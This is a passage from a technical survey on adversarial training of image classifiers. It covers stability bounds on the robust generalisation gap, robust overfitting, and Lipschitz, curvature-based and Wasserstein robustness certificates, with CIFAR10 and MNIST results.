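$$\text{gap}\le K\Big(2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}+\frac{2K}{n}\Big)\eta T.$$

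The first term grows with both the budget and the number of steps, and more data does not reduce it. If the loss is strongly convex in $\theta$ with constant $\nu$, each step also pulls the runs together, and the gap stays below $KJ/\nu+2K^2/(\nu n)$ however long training lasts. The non-convex bound, which again uses step sizes that shrink like $1/t$, has an extra term of order $KJT^q/L_{\theta\theta}$.

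*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* finds the same dependence on the budget and the number of steps when several agents train together on convex losses. *PRBench* (2025), a robustness benchmark, reuses the recursion but omits the step size from the drift, adding $J$ per step instead of $\eta J$, which makes the drift term a hundred times too large at a step size of 0.01.

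The 2022 paper also gives a lower bound on the distance between the runs, of order $\eta J\sqrt T+\eta KT/n$. The proof uses the function $J\max(0,\theta_1-v,\dots,\theta_T-v)$, where $v$ is a small threshold. One run stays at the origin, where this function is flat. In the other run, the replaced example pushes every coordinate slightly above $v$, and each later step lowers a different coordinate by $\eta J$. After $T$ of these perpendicular steps, the runs are $\eta J\sqrt T$ apart. An extra term is therefore unavoidable for approximately smooth losses in general, but the construction does not involve a neural network.

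The upper bound grows like $T$ and the lower bound like $\sqrt T$. For convex losses, an inequality from the same paper closes this difference. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the two runs' gradients on a shared example, and let $v_g=\|g_1-g_2\|$. If $v_g\ge J$, the inequality is

$$\langle g_1-g_2,\theta_1-\theta_2\rangle \ge \frac{(v_g-J)^2}{L_{\theta\theta}}.$$

Expanding the squared distance after one step, with $\eta\le1/L_{\theta\theta}$, gives

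$$\delta_{t+1}^2\le\delta_t^2-2\eta^2(v_g-J)^2+\eta^2v_g^2\le\delta_t^2+2\eta^2J^2,$$

because $v_g^2-2(v_g-J)^2$ is largest at $v_g=2J$. If $v_g<J$, convexity gives an even smaller increase. The drift from shared examples therefore adds up in squares, and the extra term in the gap is at most $K\eta J\sqrt{2T}$ instead of $K\eta JT$.

### Early stopping, averaging and the experiments

A bound on the test loss needs a bound on the training loss as well. For convex losses, the training loss exceeds its minimum by at most about $D^2/(\eta T)+K^2\eta$, where $D$ is the distance from the starting point to the minimiser. This falls with $T$ while the bound on the gap rises, so their sum is smallest at

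$$T^*=\frac{D}{\eta\sqrt{KJ+2K^2/n}}.$$

A larger budget increases $J$ and moves this point earlier. The formula supports early stopping, but $D$, $K$ and $J$ are usually unknown, so practitioners use held-out data to decide when to stop. Averaging the parameters over the whole run halves the bound on the gap, because an update made halfway through training affects only half of the parameter vectors being averaged.

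The 2022 paper tested a ResNet18 variant on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and SVHN, a data set of photographed house numbers. With a constant learning rate of 0.01 and budgets from 2/255 to 10/255, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger budgets. The fall looked roughly linear in $T$ at 2/255 and closer to $\sqrt T$ at large budgets. The bounds do not predict this change in shape. The paper does not estimate $K$ or $L_{\theta x}$ for these networks, so the experiments test the direction of the predicted effects but not their size.

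### Bounds that depend on the data

The constants in these bounds are worst cases over all inputs and parameters, so an easy data set and a hard one can receive the same bound. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, instead average over random training sets and random replacements. For convex adversarial losses and a single pass through the data, their bound is of order

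$$KJ\eta T+\frac{K}{n}\Big(\eta T\big(\sigma+\sqrt{KJ}\big)+\sqrt{\eta rT}\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradients from one example to another and $r$ is the amount by which the initial adversarial test loss exceeds its lowest possible value. The gain is in the terms divided by $n$. With no adversary and little gradient variance, they grow like $\sqrt T$ instead of $T$. The term $KJ\eta T$, which is the one supposed to account for robust overfitting, is unchanged.

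For non-convex losses, the bound also assumes that the Hessian of the clean loss with respect to $\theta$ is Lipschitz in both $\theta$ and $x$. During a single pass with shrinking steps, the parameters stay fairly close to their initial values. A Lipschitz Hessian then limits how much the curvature can differ from its initial value, so a quantity based on the initial curvature can replace the global constant $L_{\theta\theta}$ in the exponent of $T$. Starting from a point with low curvature and low adversarial loss therefore improves the bound.

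Wang, Liu and Gao wrongly state that the Hessian of the adversarial loss inherits the Lipschitz condition from the clean Hessian, apart from jumps proportional to $\varepsilon$. The earlier quadratic example, $\tfrac12\theta^2+\theta x-\tfrac c2x^2$, is a counterexample. Its second derivative with respect to $\theta$ is 1 everywhere, so under their lemma the second derivative of the adversarial loss cannot change. But with $c=0.1$, that derivative drops from 11 to 1 when the worst input reaches the limit set by $\varepsilon$. Their proof also computes the change in the gradient by integrating the Hessian, which misses any jump in the gradient at a kink. The non-convex theorem therefore needs a direct assumption about the adversarial loss that excludes the kinks that cause the extra drift.

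In experiments with a ResNet18 on four image data sets, the gap grew with the budget and was already large at 2/255. Several data-poisoning attacks, which make small changes designed to spoil training, narrowed the gap when applied to both training and test images. A bound that depends on the data can reflect this change, but one built only from worst-case constants cannot. However, the curvature result covers a single pass over the training data, and the networks in these experiments train for many. A version for several passes assumes convexity and no longer depends on the initial curvature.

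### Attacks that change abruptly

The bounds so far treat the attack as an exact maximiser or something close to it. Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, analyse the attack that training really uses. They measure its expansiveness $q$, the largest distance that the perturbed input moves per unit change in $\theta$. On a shared example, the two runs' gradients then differ by at most $(L_{\theta\theta}+qL_{\theta x})\delta_t$. The additive drift disappears, and for a finite $q$ the expected distance is at most

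$$\frac{2K}{nL_{\theta\theta}}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big(2+\frac{qL_{\theta x}}{L_{\theta\theta}}\Big)^t.$$

Unlike the earlier bounds, this one goes to zero as $n$ grows, but it at least doubles with every step. Each update moves the parameters by at most $\eta K$, so two runs can never be more than $2\eta KT$ apart. With 50,000 training examples and the largest allowed step size, the new bound is weaker than this trivial one from step 19 onwards, even if $q=0$.

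The discontinuous sign function in standard PGD makes $q$ infinite. Tian and Mao handle this by ignoring parameter changes below a small threshold. When they evaluate the network against standard PGD, their bound on the gap still converges to a nonzero constant.

They tested the role of the sign function by replacing it with $\tanh(\gamma g)$, where $g$ is a gradient coordinate and a smaller $\gamma$ gives a smoother attack. CIFAR10 training showed robust overfitting at $\gamma=10^5$, which is almost the sign function, but not at $\gamma=10$, where the gap was also smaller. However, networks trained with the smoother attack remained vulnerable to standard PGD even on their training images. The smoother function also takes shorter steps where gradients are small, so lowering $\gamma$ may reduce the effective budget as well as the expansiveness, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

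The 2022 paper concludes that training against weaker attacks worsens generalisation, because its bound increases with the error of the attack. Tian and Mao measured smaller generalisation gaps with weaker attacks, which complicates that conclusion.

### Algorithms designed to remove the extra term

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, remove the extra term by changing the optimiser. They minimise the Moreau envelope $M(u)$ of the average adversarial loss $\Phi$ by alternating two updates. The inner update trains $\theta$ to minimise $\Phi(\theta)+\tfrac p2\|\theta-u\|^2$, where the quadratic term pulls $\theta$ towards a reference point $u$. The outer update then moves $u$ part of the way towards the new $\theta$.

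For a convex $\Phi$, the inner objective is strongly convex with constant $p$. Replacing one training example changes its gradient by at most $2K/n$, so its minimiser moves by at most $2K/(pn)$. The outer update is gradient descent on $M$, which is smooth with constant $p$ even if $\Phi$ has kinks. The gradient of $M$ is $p$ times the difference between $u$ and the inner minimiser, so replacing an example changes it by at most $2K/n$. Each outer step therefore adds at most $2\eta K/n$ to the distance between the two runs, as in ordinary training on a smooth convex loss. For a non-convex loss that is smooth in $\theta$, choosing $p>L_{\theta\theta}$ keeps the inner problem strongly convex, and the distance between the runs is of order $T^q/n$ with shrinking outer steps.

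The guarantee requires solving the inner problem to within an error of order $1/(pn)$. In the convex case, this takes on the order of $n^2$ iterations. For 50,000 examples, $n^2$ is 2.5 billion, while 200 epochs with one example per step is 10 million steps.

Xiao and colleagues tested the method on a wide residual network trained on CIFAR10, with and without extra images that another model had labelled. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly under AutoAttack. TRADES is a training loss that combines the clean loss with a penalty on how much a perturbation changes the prediction.

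| Training loss | Plain SGD | Envelope method | Plain SGD, extra data | Envelope method, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss | 50.8 | 51.7 | 58.4 | 59.1 |
| TRADES | 51.9 | 55.2 | 59.5 | 62.8 |

The method stopped robust test accuracy from falling late in training, but extra data helped more, adding about 7.5 points in every case. Xiao and colleagues attribute the method's effect to removing the $\varepsilon$ term and the data's effect to the term that shrinks with $n$. Their comparisons weaken the first attribution. With the outer step sizes they use, $u$ is a running average of the inner solutions, and plain averaging of the parameters reaches similar robust accuracy without such a stability guarantee. When they kept the envelope but removed the averaging, performance was similar to plain SGD and robust overfitting remained. The benefit may therefore come from the averaging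 rather than the smoothing.

Zhang, Wang and Arora (2024), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*, prove stability for two-layer networks with smooth activations and logistic loss. When only the first layer is trained and the network is wide enough, the adversarial loss is nearly convex in the trained weights. For inputs of length at most $C$ and exact attacks, the weights from two runs of full gradient descent differ by at most order $C\eta\sqrt T+C\eta T/n$. The first term comes from kinks in the adversarial loss and does not depend on $\varepsilon$. Inexact attacks add a term that grows with the square root of their error.

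The required width is at least $H^2C^4\eta^2(T+1)^2$, where $H$ is the smoothness constant of the activation. With $H=C=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, training for 10,000 steps requires about a million hidden units. Zhang and colleagues also read this condition as a limit on training time for a given width. Descending the Moreau envelope removes the $\sqrt T$ term, but every step then requires solving another adversarial training problem. *How Does the Smoothness Approximation Method Facilitate Generalization for Federated Adversarial Learning?* (2025) studies smooth approximations of the adversarial loss for federated learning, in which separate devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

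### The size of the bounds

The bounds agree with the direction of robust overfitting but do not explain its size or timing. Even for logistic regression they soon become too large to be useful. For inputs with 3,072 coordinates between 0 and 1, as in CIFAR10, the loss has $K=\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ and $L_{\theta\theta}=768$. At $\theta=0$ the training gradient is $x/2$, so $L_{\theta x}$ for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations is at least 27.7, and a budget of 8/255 gives $J\ge1.74$.

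At the largest allowed step size, 1/768, the extra term $K\eta JT$ grows by at least 0.126 per step. After six steps it exceeds $\log2\approx0.69$, the loss of a classifier that assigns both labels a probability of 1/2. The sharper term $K\eta J\sqrt{2T}$ exceeds it after 16. After one pass through 50,000 examples, the two terms are about 6,300 and 40. Tian and Mao measured gaps of more than 30 percentage points in classification error for most of the attacks in one family they tested. Error and loss are different measures, but a bound of 40 on the loss is almost uninformative for a classifier whose loss starts at 0.69.

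The timing of robust overfitting conflicts more directly with the theory. The convex bound grows in proportion to the sum of the step sizes. With learning rates of 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for 50 and 0.001 for 50, about 95% of that growth comes before the first learning rate cut. Yet robust test accuracy under this schedule starts to fall around that cut. The non-convex recursion gives later epochs more weight because it multiplies the existing distance at each step, but its relative growth per step also slows when the learning rate drops. Rice, Wong and Kolter found that robust overfitting depends closely on the learning rate schedule.

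An upper bound can also be large when the true gap is small, so it cannot establish that kinks cause overfitting. Tian and Mao acknowledge this limitation of their bound but consider their experiments supportive. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists several other explanations for the gap that do not require the adversarial loss to have kinks, including a greater need for labelled data, the limited expressive power of networks and the influence of particular subsets of adversarial examples.

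## Robustness certificates that rest on smoothness in the input

A certificate concerns one trained network and usually one input, unlike stability bounds, which describe what training does on average. Because the parameters are fixed, only smoothness in the input matters, and most certificates use the smoothness of the network's class scores instead of its loss.

### The margin and its steepest slope

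Let $m_j(x)$ be the score of the predicted class minus the score of class $j$. The prediction can change only if one of these margins falls to zero. If $m_j$ has Lipschitz constant $L_j$, a perturbation of length $r$ lowers it by at most $L_jr$, so every perturbation shorter than

$$\min_j \frac{m_j(x)}{L_j}$$

is safe. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), which studies certificates under the rounding of computer arithmetic, describes this check with a separate constant for each competing class.

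A simpler version uses one Lipschitz constant for the whole vector of scores. The difference between two scores can change at most $\sqrt2$ times as fast as the vector, which is why $\sqrt2$ appears in the radius in Luo and colleagues' survey. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) state the result for any $\ell_p$ norm in *Lipschitz Thinking*, where the factor is $2^{1/q}$ with $1/p+1/q=1$, so it is 2 for $\ell_\infty$.

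Once the Lipschitz constant is known, computing the certificate takes one forward pass. The certificate guarantees that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, where two classes tie. It equals that distance only if the margin shrinks at the maximum rate the Lipschitz constant allows all the way to the boundary. A large margin alone does not guarantee that the boundary is far away. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR10 image on which an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 that falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 certifies a radius of about 0.24 around the same image, which requires a margin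 of only 0.34 under the formula.

The certificate divides by the Lipschitz constant, so underestimating the constant produces a false guarantee. Brau and colleagues describe a formal verification project that found exploitable flaws in the code of a published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified a network as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples within that radius.

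### Adding the gradient and a curvature bound

The slope of the margin at the input may be much lower than its Lipschitz constant $L$. Let $m$ be the margin at $x$ against one competing class, $g$ the length of its gradient there, and $K$ a curvature bound, which limits how fast this gradient can change. (In earlier sections $K$ was a Lipschitz constant.) The descent lemma, applied to the margin, gives

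$$m_j(x+\delta) \ge m - g\|\delta\| - \frac K2\|\delta\|^2 .$$

The right-hand side stays positive until $\|\delta\|$ reaches

$$r = \frac{-g+\sqrt{g^2+2Km}}{K},$$

and the smallest such $r$ over all competing classes is a certified radius. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derive this formula for any $\ell_p$ norm, with $g$ measured in the dual norm. As $K$ approaches zero, the radius approaches $m/g$, the exact distance for a linear function.

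Take $m=1$, $g=0.5$ and $L=1$. The Lipschitz certificate gives a radius of 1.0 whatever the curvature. The other columns depend on $K$.

| Curvature bound $K$ | Lipschitz radius | Curvature radius | Radius from both bounds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 1.06 |

The curvature radius is at least as large as the Lipschitz radius if and only if

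$$K \le \frac{2L(L-g)}{m},$$

which is 1 in this example. Entesari and colleagues prove the corresponding condition for several classes. Curvature therefore helps when the network is much flatter at the input than at its steepest point. It also helps more when the margin is small, because the quadratic term grows with the square of the distance and eventually dominates. With $K=1$ and the same slopes, a margin of 0.25 gives a curvature radius of 0.37 against a Lipschitz radius of 0.25. For a margin of 4, the radii are 2.37 and 4.

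The last column of the table uses both bounds at once. At distance $t$ from the input, the slope is at most the smaller of $L$ and $g+Kt$, and adding up this slope along the path limits the total fall of the margin. If $m$ exceeds $(L^2-g^2)/(2K)$, the resulting radius is

$$\frac mL+\frac{(L-g)^2}{2KL},$$

and for smaller margins it equals the curvature radius. Any valid curvature bound thus improves on the Lipschitz certificate when $g<L$, though the improvement is slight if $K$ is large.

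The gradient term is essential. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) examines a published second-order certificate that omits this term when bounding how much the loss can rise if a network's features change. At the end of training, the gradients of different examples can cancel in the average even though none of them is zero. In the paper's counterexample, no perturbation shorter than 0.0299 should raise the loss by more than 0.0001 according to the published formula, but a perturbation of length 0.01 raises it by 0.00232, or 23 times the tolerance. At that average rate of increase, the loss would exceed the tolerance after a distance of about 0.0004.

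### The nearest adversarial point by duality

The closed formula allows for the worst function that has the given margin, gradient and curvature bound. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, use the network's actual scores away from the input as well. They look for the point on the decision boundary nearest to the input $x_0$, which means minimising $\tfrac12\|x-x_0\|^2$ subject to $m_j(x)=0$. That problem is hard because the boundary can have any shape. They replace the constraint with a multiplier $\eta$:

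$$d(\eta)=\min_x\Big\{\tfrac12\|x-x_0\|^2+\eta\,m_j(x)\Big\}.$$

At a boundary point the second term is zero, so $d(\eta)$ is at most half the squared distance to the boundary. Every $\eta$ therefore gives a valid lower bound if one can solve the minimisation. A curvature bound makes this possible because the quadratic term curves upwards by 1 in every direction and $\eta m_j$ curves downwards by at most $\eta K$, so their sum is convex for $0\le\eta\le1/K$. Sinha and colleagues make their attack problem concave in the same way.

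The algorithm tries up to 30 values of $\eta$ by bisection, with up to 20 gradient steps for each. If the minimiser $\hat x$ at the best $\eta$ lies on the decision boundary, $d(\eta)$ equals half the squared distance from $x_0$ to $\hat x$. No boundary point can then be nearer, so $\hat x$ is the nearest adversarial point for that class. Otherwise, $\eta$ stops at its limit of $1/K$ while the margin at $\hat x$ is still positive. The distance to $\hat x$ is still a valid certificate, but the boundary may be further away.

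The line from $x_0$ to the nearest boundary point $x^*$ meets the boundary at a right angle, so the required $\eta$ equals the distance between the two points divided by $\|\nabla m_j(x^*)\|$. The method is therefore exact if that distance is less than $\|\nabla m_j(x^*)\|/K$, which means a smaller curvature bound $K$ makes exact answers more common.

Singla and Feizi tested this on MNIST with fully connected sigmoid networks that had 1,024 units per hidden layer. After ordinary training, the method found the nearest point for 2.24% of the test images with two layers, 0.12% with three and 0.01% with four. Adding the curvature bound to the training loss as a penalty raised these shares to 44.17%, 22.59% and 19.53%. Clean accuracy fell by half a percentage point for the two-layer network and by three percentage points for the four-layer network.

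They also combined the penalty with adversarial training, using a dual version of the attack to find the perturbed inputs. The next table gives results, in percent, on MNIST at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. The competing methods propagate bounds on each unit's possible values through the network layer by layer. Each row shows the competing method with the highest certified accuracy.

| Layers | Clean accuracy, curvature method | Certified accuracy, curvature method | Clean accuracy, best rival | Certified accuracy, best rival |
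|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.68 | 69.79 | 89.49 | 44.96 |
| 3 | 97.43 | 57.78 | 87.77 | 44.74 |
| 4 | 95.60 | 53.19 | 90.17 | 44.66 |

On Fashion-MNIST, a similar data set of clothing images, the advantage in certified accuracy was smaller, at 5.8 points with two layers and 1.5 points with four. The method performs worse as networks get deeper because the curvature bound becomes looser with each layer.

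Singla and Feizi normally checked only the class with the second-highest score. A class with a lower score can have a closer decision boundary if its score rises faster in some direction. Their percentages therefore cover only switches to the runner-up, which may make the comparison with methods that check every class too favorable to theirs.

The certificate works well only on networks trained to have low curvature. At a radius of 0.5, sigmoid networks with ordinary training had certified accuracies of 54.17% with two layers and zero with three or four. The curvature penalty alone raised these to 83.53%, 88.33% and 89.61%, and adding adversarial training brought all three above 93%. For the four-layer network with ordinary training, the certificate gave an average certified radius of 0.0045, while CROWN, an existing method that bounds the network by linear functions, gave 0.195. With the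 penalty, the certificate averaged 1.05 and CROWN 0.41.

A local curvature bound can certify larger radii for a network that was not trained for low curvature. Once the global bound has certified some radius, one can recompute $K$ for that smaller region, certify a larger radius, and repeat. Five rounds raised the certified accuracy of the ordinary two-layer network from 54.17% to 58.06%, but the procedure made little difference for networks trained with the penalty.

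### Closed-form radii and certified attacks

The closed formula of Entesari and colleagues needs one gradient per competing class, whereas the duality method may need hundreds. With the same $K$, the best value of $d(\eta)$ implies a radius at least as large as the formula's, so the formula is faster but can be less precise.

Entesari and colleagues recover part of the loss by using better constants. The certificate only compares the input $x$ with other points, so instead of a constant that holds for every pair, they use an "anchored" constant that fixes one of the two points at $x$. For the tanh function, the global Lipschitz constant is 1, but the constant anchored at 2 is 0.58. On MNIST, they fed their own curvature bound and that of Singla and Feizi into the same duality algorithm for a six-layer network. Their own bound gave larger certified radii, and the difference came from the bound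 because the algorithm was the same.

Smoothness can also prove that an adversarial example exists. Moving a distance $r$ straight down the gradient of the margin leaves a margin of at most $m-gr+\tfrac K2r^2$. If $g^2\ge2Km$, this reaches zero at

$$r=\frac{g-\sqrt{g^2-2Km}}{K}.$$

The decision boundary is therefore at most this far from the input. With $m=1$ and $g=0.5$, the condition requires $K\le0.125$. At $K=0.1$, the distance to the boundary must be between 1.71 and 2.76. At $K=0.2$, which violates the condition, there is still a certified safe radius but no certified attack.

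Entesari and colleagues applied this to a six-layer network on CIFAR10 with a clean accuracy of 56.19%. At a Euclidean radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), the certified accuracy was 47.16%. Certified attacks within that radius existed for 645 of the 10,000 test images, so the true robust accuracy was at most 49.74%. PGD gave a tighter upper bound of 48.46%, since each adversarial example it finds proves that the network is not robust on that image. The certified attacks made a search unnecessary for those 645 images but did not narrow the range further.

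They then trained CIFAR10 networks with the curvature bound as a penalty. The table compares the results with those of two methods that control only the Lipschitz constant. CRM enlarges the certified margin during training, and SLL builds the network from layers with Lipschitz constant 1. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Training | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
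|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 0.7 million parameters | CRM | 58.6 | 36.3 | 18.4 | 7.4 |
| Convolutional, 0.7 million parameters | Curvature penalty | 61.2 | 49.5 | 33.4 | 17.0 |
| Fully connected, 4 million parameters | CRM | 60.6 | 42.7 | 24.8 | 12.6 |
| Fully connected, 4 million parameters | Curvature penalty | 62.1 | 52.1 | 40.8 | 29.2 |
| SLL, 1 million parameters | SLL alone | 57.2 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 26.5 |
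| SLL, 1 million parameters | SLL and curvature penalty | 53.2 | 46.6 | 39.3 | 31.6 |

The penalty raised certified accuracy in every comparison but lowered the SLL network's clean accuracy by four points. The experiments changed training and certification together, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from a flatter network and how much from a better certificate.

### Certifying the average loss over nearby distributions

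Sinha and colleagues certify the average loss instead of individual predictions. Their certificate covers all distributions whose Wasserstein distance from the data is at most some $\rho$ (a Wasserstein ball). If the transport cost is half the squared Euclidean distance, and changing a label has infinite cost, an adversary can move each input $x_0$ to a new point $x$ as long as the average of $\tfrac12\|x-x_0\|^2$ is at most $\rho$. With $\rho=0.02$, it can move every input by 0.2, or move one input in a hundred by 2 and leave the rest unchanged.

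The worst average loss in the ball satisfies a duality formula. With $P_0$ for the data distribution and $\phi_\gamma$ for the robust loss under penalty $\gamma$,

$$\sup_{P:\,W(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P\,f(\theta,x)=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\,\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_0)\Big\}.$$

The certificate needs only one direction of this equation. By the definition of $\phi_\gamma$, moving $x_0$ to $x$ gives a loss of at most $\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_0)+\tfrac\gamma2\|x-x_0\|^2$. The average of $\tfrac12\|x-x_0\|^2$ is at most $\rho$, so the average loss is at most $\gamma\rho$ plus the average of $\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_0)$. This holds for every $\gamma\ge0$ without smoothness. Smoothness is needed to compute $\phi_\gamma$, because it ensures that gradient ascent reliably finds the maximum when $\gamma>L_{xx}$.

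The earlier example $f(\theta,x)=\tfrac12\theta^2+2\theta x+\tfrac32x^2$ shows how the choice of $\gamma$ affects the certificate. At $\theta=1$ and $x_0=0$, the clean loss is 0.5 and the robust loss is $0.5+2/(\gamma-3)$. For $\rho=0.02$, the certificate is 1.6 at $\gamma=5$ and 0.96 at $\gamma=13$. The second value is exact, since moving the input to 0.2 produces a loss of 0.96. For $\gamma=5$, the worst input is 1, which corresponds to $\rho=0.5$, and at that larger $\rho$ the certificate of 4 equals the true worst loss. In general, the certificate is tight when $\rho$ equals the perturbation budget that the worst inputs for the chosen $\gamma$ require.

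In practice, the robust loss is averaged over $n$ training examples, so a guarantee for new data must include a statistical error term. Sinha and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, the bound holds with this term added for all $\theta$, $\rho$ and $\gamma$ at once. For a loss that is Lipschitz in $d$ bounded parameters, the error is of order $\sqrt{d/n}+\sqrt{t/n}$. With a million parameters and 60,000 images, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 4, before any constants. They concede that the term may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave it out of their plots. They also prove that the average distance to the worst inputs is similar on training and new data, with an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. That proof relies on the worst input moving at a bounded rate as the parameters change.

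Applying the certificate directly to a fixed set of test inputs removes the error term and gives an upper bound on their average adversarial loss, because moving each input by at most $\varepsilon$ has a transport cost of at most $\varepsilon^2/2$. This bound also limits the number of errors. When a network misclassifies an input, it gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy loss is at least $\log2$. A certified average loss of 0.1 therefore allows errors on at most about 14% of the inputs, but doesn't identify which ones.

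### The experiments of Sinha and colleagues

To compare activations, Sinha and colleagues trained tiny networks on points in the plane, labelled by whether they lay inside or outside a circle. They removed the points near the circle, and about 70% of the rest lay inside, so a robust classifier should move its boundary outwards and keep it round. With their penalty, the boundary moved outwards for both activations, but it was nearly symmetric with ELU and remained irregular with ReLU. The penalised problem was strongly concave over the training data for the ELU network, but the theory does not guarantee this for ReLU. The comparison illustrates the theory, though only visually and on a toy problem.

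On MNIST they used a convolutional ELU network. Every training method they compared reached at least 99% clean accuracy. Under PGD attacks in both the Euclidean and $\ell_\infty$ norms, their network made fewer errors than networks trained with PGD or the fast gradient method.

The advantage did not extend to large attack budgets. Halving the penalty, which makes strong concavity fail more often, made the differences between the methods less clear. When the other methods were trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a large budget, the penalty method did better than they did on clean images and small perturbations but worse under large attacks, especially $\ell_\infty$ ones.

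A last experiment applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 steps. During training, an adversary perturbed the state that followed each action. In the original environment, the ordinary and the robust agent both balanced the pole for almost all 400 steps. With a heavier pole, the ordinary agent lasted 150 steps on average and the robust one 334. Under stronger gravity, the averages were 190 and 399. This agent stored its values in a table of discrete states, so the result supports training against perturbations but is not evidence about smoothness.

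### Where the distributional certificate can be too low

The certificate requires the true maximum of the penalised loss. An attack that stops at a lower value makes the computed $\phi_\gamma$ too small, and the upper bound may then lie below the worst-case loss. A weak attack therefore invalidates the guarantee, whereas in adversarial training it only makes training less effective.

This can happen even in one dimension. Take the loss $1-\cos x$ at $x_0=0$, which has smoothness constant 1, and set $\gamma=0.2$. The slope at 0 is zero, so gradient ascent from the original input never moves and returns a robust loss of 0. The true value is about 1.18, attained near $x=2.6$. For $\rho=0.5$, the computed certificate is $0.2\times0.5=0.1$, but the adversary can move the input to 1, where the loss is 0.46. With any $\gamma$ above 1, the penalised loss is concave, so its maximum is 0 and the certificate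 is a valid bound of at least 0.5.

In the MNIST experiment of Sinha and colleagues, the penalised problem was strongly concave at 98% of the training points. Gradient ascent may still miss the maximum at the other 2%, and checking Hessians at the training points cannot rule out a higher maximum elsewhere. A proven upper bound on $L_{xx}$ would rule out both problems, but it may require a penalty so large that the certificate covers only tiny perturbations.

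In their plots, the certificate holds against the worst-case loss on test data. However, they computed that loss with the same kind of gradient ascent as the certificate. If the ascent misses a maximum on both training and test data, the certificate can appear to hold while both curves are too low.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The leading deterministic certificates now come from networks made of layers with Lipschitz constant 1 and no longer use curvature. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduced one such network, BRONet, and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduced a larger successor. For both, the certified radius at each input is its margin divided by $\sqrt2$. The table gives their CIFAR10 results, in percent, next to those of the best curvature-trained network at 36/255 from the experiments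 above. "Generated data" means extra training images from an image generator.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, curvature penalty | 4 million | 62.1 | 52.1 | 40.8 | 29.2 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| BRONet, generated data | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
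| LipNeXt, generated data | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Network size accounts for part of the difference. The SLL network with 1 million parameters had a certified accuracy of 45.0% at 36/255, while the 236-million-parameter version that Hu and colleagues list reached 64.8%. The table therefore does not show that a curvature penalty would fail in a large network.

LipNeXt could not use a curvature certificate because its activation takes the absolute value of some coordinates, so the scores have kinks and no finite $K$ exists. Its orthogonal layers also reduce how much a curvature bound could improve the certificate. They preserve the length of vectors, which helps keep the gradient $g$ from falling far below $L$, and the improvement, $(L-g)^2/(2KL)$ in the formula above, vanishes when $g=L$.

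On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a LipNeXt model with two billion parameters reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. A separately trained model of the same size reached 22.4% at a radius of 1.

Adversarial training still gives higher accuracy against larger perturbations, but it doesn't prove that the network is robust to them. The best CIFAR10 result that Brau and colleagues cite is 74% accuracy under attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, after training on 300 million generated images. That budget allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, whereas the largest radius in the table is 108/255, or about 0.42.

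## How the input-side constants are bounded

Certificates need upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant or curvature, derived from the weights, because an underestimate makes a certificate false. Sampling gradients gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, which is at least as large as the gradient norm at any input. Sampling more inputs may raise this lower bound but cannot rule out a steeper point elsewhere. Sampled gradients can still show how loose the upper bounds might be.

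### Multiplying the layer norms

A feedforward network alternates between matrices $W_0,\dots,W_\ell$ and activation functions. By the chain rule, its Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs) is

$$W_\ell D_\ell W_{\ell-1}\cdots D_1W_0,$$

where each $D_i$ is a diagonal matrix of activation slopes at the given input. For ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, these slopes lie between 0 and 1, so no $D_i$ can lengthen a vector. The product $\|W_\ell\|\cdots\|W_0\|$ is therefore an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, where $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ stretches any vector.

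Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of a weight matrix $W$ by repeatedly multiplying a vector by $W^\top W$ and rescaling it. For convolutions, whose full matrices are huge, Scaman and Virmaux obtain $W^\top Wx$ as the gradient of $\tfrac12\|Wx\|^2$, which standard software can compute. Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so a strict certificate has to allow for the remaining error.

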